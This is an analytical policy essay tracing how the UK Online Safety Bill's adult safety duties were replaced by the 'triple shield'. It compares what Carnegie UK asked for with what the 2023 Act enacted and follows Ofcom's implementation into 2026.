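Carnegie UK had made a similar proposal in 2016, when it worked with the MP Anna Turley on a bill that would have filtered threatening messages unless the user asked otherwise. Labour's amendments to this effect also lost by eight to six. Scully argued that a compulsory default would defeat the purpose of letting adults choose, and that government should not decide what legal content they see. His first point is weak, because an adult who can turn a filter off still has a choice. His second is stronger. Most people leave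 settings alone, so a compulsory default would have hidden much lawful speech from them, including speech that the filter had misclassified.

The tools in the old clause 14 were also optional, but Donelan made this fault matter more by removing the duties around them. Lord Lipsey, a member of the Lords committee, said that people who did not want to kill themselves might block suicide content to little benefit, while those who did would want as much of it as they could get. His objection also applies to filters that are on by default, since a determined person would turn them off. Woods accepted that switching the tools on by default was "not a complete solution".

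### An eating-disorder post and a false cure

Suppose an adult posts tips for hiding extreme fasting from relatives and encourages others to try it, without breaking any law. Content promoting eating disorders was on the July list. Once the minister had designated it, a Category 1 service would have had to assess and disclose the risk, apply its stated policy and offer a tool for avoiding such posts, but it could have left the post up.

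After December the service still had to offer the tool, and the tool had to work better. The service did not have to find out how common such posts were or tell anybody. It had to enforce its terms if they prohibited such posts, and it generally could not remove the posts if its terms allowed them. A woman recovering from anorexia would have had a somewhat better filter than before, if she found it and turned it on, but less information for deciding whether to join the service.

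Carnegie UK also asked whether Ofcom would take account of advertising when it judged the tools, since a young person with an eating disorder might filter out the posts and still receive targeted advertisements for nutritional supplements. It made a related criticism of the terms-of-service duties, which deal with bans, removals and restrictions but barely cover recommender systems or other design choices. It added that a service that offered filters for more than the listed content, without mentioning this in its terms, might break the new rule against unauthorised restrictions. The government wanted less removal, but the duties it had written were mostly about removal and might have discouraged services from offering broader filters as an alternative.

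The change made a bigger difference to a post claiming that drinking bleach cures cancer, an example Dorries had used in July. Before the change, the service would have had the same duties as for the post about fasting. Under the new list, it did not even have to offer a filter. If its terms prohibited false health claims, it had to enforce them. Otherwise, it had to leave the post alone unless the post was illegal.

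Scully told the committee that the Bill's new false communications offence would cover people who encouraged others to drink bleach. The offence would apply only if the sender knew the claim was false and intended to cause harm. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected in its *Parliamentary briefing* (2023) that these requirements would probably exclude most of the health misinformation it sees. Someone who believes drinking bleach is a cure would not commit the offence by recommending it, even though a reader who follows the advice is in just as much danger.

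### Adult choice and free speech

The best argument for the triple shield is that the large platforms already prohibited most of the content in dispute. Scully gave the example of the racist abuse of England footballers after the Euro 2020 final, which broke most platforms' rules but appeared anyway. If the problem is that companies do not enforce their own rules, requiring them to do so may protect more people than requiring them to publish a risk assessment. Users whose posts are removed also gain a right of appeal. Collins also thought it more democratic for Parliament to create a new offence whenever it wanted to regulate more speech. Leadbeater objected to treating the internet like any other place, because a remark in a pub reaches two or three friends and a post may reach millions.

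Carnegie UK replied that the government had not shown that its approach would work. It cited a government survey in which the share of adults who did not feel safe online rose from 38% in late 2021 to 45% in the summer of 2022. Both figures predate the announcement, so although they show that people were worried, they are no basis for choosing between the two schemes.

Some opponents of the adult duties were not satisfied either. In *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies*, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, agreed with Donelan that the old provisions would probably have led to over-removal, but called the replacement "state-mandated enforcement" of companies' own rules. A platform could restrict whatever it liked as long as it said so in its terms, and a user could complain that it had broken the contract but not that it had violated a right.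 Edina Harbinja, a legal academic who had argued for dropping the duties, told the Communications and Digital Committee that doing so had not shifted the balance significantly towards free speech. She was more concerned about the children's safety duties, which might lead companies to restrict adults as a precaution, and about the low standard of proof companies would have to use when judging whether posts were illegal.

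The Open Rights Group and Carnegie UK both complained that the second shield left companies free to set the rules. Carnegie UK feared that companies would use this freedom to tolerate harmful material, while the Open Rights Group feared they would use it to suppress lawful speech, and the amendments allowed both.

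## What Carnegie UK sought afterwards and what became law

By March 2023 the Bill had reached the House of Lords, and Carnegie UK was no longer asking for the adult safety duties to be restored. In a briefing for peers, *Amendments to strengthen the Online Safety Bill "Triple Shield"*, it wrote that ministers had consciously weakened the protection of adults, "which is their prerogative", but that the replacement, the triple shield, needed tightening to work properly. The Commons had already voted the old duties out, so amendments that kept the triple shield had a better chance of passing. Lord Lipsey and Lord McNally still tried to restore adult risk assessments, but Carnegie UK supported narrower changes.

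### Repairing the triple shield

The briefing recommended five main changes:

- **Assessments.** Category 1 companies would assess how far they had carried out their duties on user tools and terms of service, and send the results to Ofcom every six months.
- **Minimum terms.** Terms of service would have to be "adequate and appropriate", as Ofcom's guidance defined it, and cover the kinds of content on the government's list. Smaller services and search engines would have to comply too.
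- **Tools on by default.** Filters would operate until a user turned them off.
- **Emerging harms.** Ofcom would report on trends in harm and could recommend that the regime cover new types or drop old ones.
- **Women and girls.** Ofcom would write a code of practice on violence against them.

Carnegie UK called the first of these a risk assessment, but the amendments would have had a company report on whether it was complying with its duties. The deleted clause 12 had required it to examine the risks to adults on its service. The request on emerging harms would have partly made up for this by having Ofcom look for dangers that companies no longer had to report.

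### The Lords debate

Peers debated the assessments and minimum terms on 9 May, as transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (5th Day)*. The Conservative Baroness Fraser asked why anybody would think a risk assessment threatened free speech. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said users could not make informed decisions about joining a service without basic information about the harms on it. Both speeches follow Carnegie UK's briefing closely, in places almost word for word.

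Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied that companies would in any case "need internally to assess the likelihood" of adults encountering the listed content, because this affected which tools were proportionate. That confirmed Carnegie UK's suspicion that risk assessment had become implicit and private. He also objected that formal assessments would let companies mark their own homework, a weak objection because the Bill already relied on companies' own assessments for illegal content and for children. Clement-Jones asked whether Ofcom wouldn't find it easier to judge compliance if it had an assessment. Parkinson answered by describing the guidance Ofcom would write and the information it could demand.

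He had a better case against minimum terms. He said that if the law made companies write terms about particular kinds of legal content, they would infer that the government thought it harmful, and would ban it. He also thought Ofcom would gain too much say over what adults could read. That was a fair criticism of "adequate and appropriate", the standard the amendment left to Ofcom, but it was less fair to the requirement that terms cover the listed subjects, since a company could have met that by stating that it allowed such content.

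Other peers thought the terms-of-service duties already went too far. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, wanted to delete nearly all of the clause that made the largest companies enforce their terms. He said companies write those terms for their own commercial advantage, and often under foreign law, so Ofcom would be enforcing rules Parliament had never approved. He imagined a Russian platform, popular in Britain, whose terms banned any post containing both "war" and "Ukraine". Baroness Fox called the clause a way of outsourcing "the grubby job of censorship" to multinational companies.

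Parkinson replied that the duties covered only the service as British users saw it, and that Ofcom would check a company's systems rather than enforce individual terms. This does not answer the Russian example, in which the offending term applies to British users. A better answer is that the largest services also have to apply their moderation in the same way to a wide diversity of political opinion. That duty became section 17 of the Act, and such a ban would be hard to reconcile with it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, sympathised with Moylan but drew the opposite conclusion, that if companies' terms were a poor basis for law, Parliament and Ofcom should set minimum standards based on British law.

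Viscount Colville, another crossbencher, said the filters could limit free speech. Someone who blocks posts about eating disorders might also lose posts about nutrition, and a filter for hatred might remove satire. He gave this as a reason to make companies assess their tools, but it is also a reason not to switch them on for everybody.

### The July concessions

The government conceded two points that summer. The Carnegie team welcomed both in *Strengthening the user empowerment tools in The Online Safety Bill* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023), as the Bill began its Report stage in the Lords in July.

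The first concession, now section 14 of the Online Safety Act 2023, requires a Category 1 company to assess how much of the listed content its service carries and how likely adults are to come across it. The company must take account of its algorithms, functions and business model, and consider whether particular groups are more likely to see content that especially affects them. It must repeat the assessment before any significant change to the service, and publish a summary in its terms. The findings help determine which tools it must offer.

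Section 14 differs from the amendment Carnegie UK had supported, and in some ways improves on it. It brings back much of the deleted clause 12, including the published summary, whereas the amendment would only have had companies report on their own compliance. But it covers only the content on the fixed list, which leaves out false cures, and it does not require companies to assess harm. The children's risk assessment in section 11 covers the "nature, and severity" of the harm children might suffer, but section 14 has no such wording. For example, two services might each find that one adult in fifty is likely to see posts promoting self-harm. If the posts are vague encouragement on one service and detailed instructions on the other, section 14 does not require either company to report how much more dangerous the instructions are.

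The second concession was a prompt, which Woods and colleagues described as a "forced choice" about whether to use the tools. Section 15 is looser. A company must run a system that "seeks to ensure" that every registered adult gets the earliest possible chance to keep or change each tool's default setting. The company chooses the default, which may be off. A user who ignores the prompt stays on that setting, although the company must keep offering the choice.

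The prompt to choose whether to use the filters partly addresses Carnegie UK's concern about people in crisis, because they no longer have to look for the filters themselves. The Carnegie team also thought it would help people turning 18, who lose the law's protections for children. It helps less when someone declines the filters while well and becomes suicidal a year later, because the duty to prompt ends once the user has made a choice about every tool.

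The team asked for two further changes in July. They wanted a separate switch for each kind of harm, because a single switch might put off people affected by only one kind. They also wanted the Bill to rule out charging for the tools, since Twitter had started to charge for verification and some other features.

### Small but risky services

All of these duties fall only on Category 1 services, so their reach depends on how those services are chosen. As the Bill stood in July 2023, a service had to be large to qualify. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, objected that this left out small sites dedicated to hatred and harassment, and that other sites might stay small to avoid regulation. They supported an amendment by Baroness Morgan that changed one word, so that a service could qualify by its size or its functions instead of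 needing to meet both tests.

The change became law, but it has had no effect on which services are in Category 1. Schedule 11 now allows the minister to set a threshold that does not depend on user numbers. Ofcom considered such a threshold and advised against it in February 2024, and the minister followed that advice in regulations the next year. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that it cannot put a service with too few users on the Category 1 register, however risky the service is. Under the Act, the minister had to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service. That test tends to select large platforms because it measures reach rather than harm.

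Small services must still deal with illegal content and protect children, and the criminal law now covers more of their content. In December 2025 the government added encouraging serious self-harm to the priority offences, the crimes services must do the most to prevent. But a small forum whose adult members legally swap tips for extreme fasting has no more duty towards those adults than it would have had under the 2022 Bill.

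### Requests and results

The table compares Carnegie UK's requests of March and July 2023 with the final Online Safety Act. Sections 71 to 73 of the Act contain the terms-of-service duties.

| Requested | Enacted | Not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the user tools, sent to Ofcom every six months | Assessment of how common the listed content is and how likely adults are to see it (s. 14); published summary (s. 15(8)); copy to Ofcom (s. 23) | Six-monthly reports; any assessment of compliance or of the severity of harm |
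| Assessment of the terms-of-service duties | Nothing | The whole request |
| Minimum standards for terms | Terms on removals and bans must be clear, detailed and consistently applied (s. 72(4)); Ofcom guidance (s. 73) | Any duty to have rules for adults on the listed content; the "adequate and appropriate" standard |
| Tools on by default | An early choice to keep or change the default (s. 15(5)) | A default of "on" |
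| Ofcom duty to look for emerging harms | Regular review of content harmful to children (s. 63) | An equivalent for adults |
| Code on violence against women and girls | Ofcom guidance (s. 54) | A code of practice |
| A separate choice for each harm | A choice for each tool (s. 15(5)) | A separate tool for each harm |
| No charge for the tools | Tools available to all adults and easy to access (s. 15(4)) | An express ban on charging |
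| Small, risky services in Category 1 | Power to set a threshold without user numbers (Sch. 11) | Any duty to use the power |

### Carnegie UK's verdict

The Bill became law on 26 October 2023. The same day, Sarah Davidson, Carnegie UK's chief executive, wrote in *Online safety and Carnegie UK* (2023) that the foundation had been instrumental in making the triple shield "more robust". She said it had helped secure risk-based changes to the duties on user tools and terms of service.

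Davidson was right about the tools. Without the July concessions, companies would have decided privately how much of the listed content they carried, and adults would have had no published summary and no prompt. Peers also borrowed from the March briefing, which supports her claim that Carnegie UK influenced the result. Her claim about terms of service is much harder to defend, because Carnegie UK mainly asked for an assessment and minimum standards there and got neither. The Act still does not require a company to have any rule on whether adults may post legal content that promotes self-harm. Davidson also claimed credit for bringing small, high-harm platforms into the regime, but the Act only made it possible to place them in Category 1.

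Other statements from Carnegie UK celebrated the law, with some reservations. In a press release, *New social media law will reduce harm says Carnegie UK* (2023), Perrin said that the law would bring social media into line with other industries and that much depended on how it was implemented. A month earlier, in *It's (nearly) here*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) had admitted that gaps remained and that they would have liked more improvements. They also wrote that the Act ended self-regulation and that companies could "no longer choose what to do". That is too strong for content that is legal for adults, because companies still choose their own rules on it and the law only makes them keep to those rules.

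Carnegie UK closed its online safety programme that October, as its *Online harms resource page* records. Woods and Walsh continued the work through a new body, the Online Safety Act Network. The Network's published views are its own, not Carnegie UK's.

### Three years later

The parts of the triple shield that deal with legal content have still not taken effect. Ofcom did not publish the register of Category 1 services until 10 July 2026. A service qualifies if it has a recommender system and more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share one another's posts. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists eleven in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Mumsnet, the forum Index on Censorship had worried about, is in Category 2B and has none of the Category 1 duties on tools or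 terms.

Some duties do not take effect as soon as a service is placed on the register. *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2025* lists sections 14 and 15 as formally in force since 10 January 2024. But the law firm Slaughter and May explains that companies do not have to offer the tools until Ofcom's code of practice is final and in force. Their first assessments are due three months after Ofcom publishes its final guidance. *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026) listed sections 71 and 72, on terms of service, as not yet in force in July 2026, although ministers had brought part of section 72 into force earlier.

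*Ofcom's approach to implementing the Online Safety Act*, a timetable first published in 2023 and updated in July 2026, schedules final guidance on terms of service for early 2027 and everything else by the middle of that year. It attributes the delay to a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to the regulations that set the thresholds. The case ended in August 2025 with the thresholds intact, but Ofcom revised its plans in response to the judgment. It then let companies comment on its provisional decisions in spring 2026. Wikipedia is not in Category 1, though it is on a watch list of services close to the threshold.

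The lawsuit accounts for only part of the delay, since the government had taken about a year to turn Ofcom's advice into regulations. Slaughter and May adds that Parliament had left Ofcom to settle many of the hardest questions. The extra duties may be delayed further for some services, because a company that appeals against its place on the register does not have to carry them out until the tribunal decides.

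Category 1 companies had until November 2026 to publish summaries of their risk assessments for illegal content and for children. Summaries about the legal content adults may see will not appear until 2027, and few people may read them. Ofcom's *Volume 4* (2026), part of its consultation on the new duties, cites a survey in which only 19% of internet users said they had ever needed to look at a social media company's terms.

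Ofcom's drafts would meet some of Carnegie UK's requests that Parliament did not. Ofcom's *User Empowerment Assessment Guidance* (2026) asks companies to rate how likely adults are to see each category of content, from negligible to high, and to review the assessment at least once a year. The draft code would let users choose which of three categories to avoid: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or hate and abuse. This is close to the separate switches Carnegie UK wanted. The draft guidance on terms of service covers plain language, training for moderators and telling users about changes, but leaves companies free to decide what they prohibit.

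### Have companies diluted their terms?

Carnegie UK had warned that companies might drop rules to avoid having to enforce them. There is no evidence yet on whether they will, because the duty to enforce has not begun. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, but it had no enforceable duty under section 72 then, and Ofcom did not place Facebook and Instagram in Category 1 until eighteen months later. Meta might have been preparing for the duties, but the timing alone is no reason to think so.

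Ofcom's draft code may even give companies a reason to ban the listed content. According to Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026), a service that prohibits all of this content in its terms would not have to offer the filters and warnings for it. Those tools cost money, so some companies might prefer a ban. They would have to enforce it once section 72 is in force, and users would have no filter for the posts that moderators missed. Parkinson had rejected minimum terms because they might encourage companies to prohibit legal speech, and this exemption could have the same effect. The consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and Ofcom may still change the exemption before the code becomes final.
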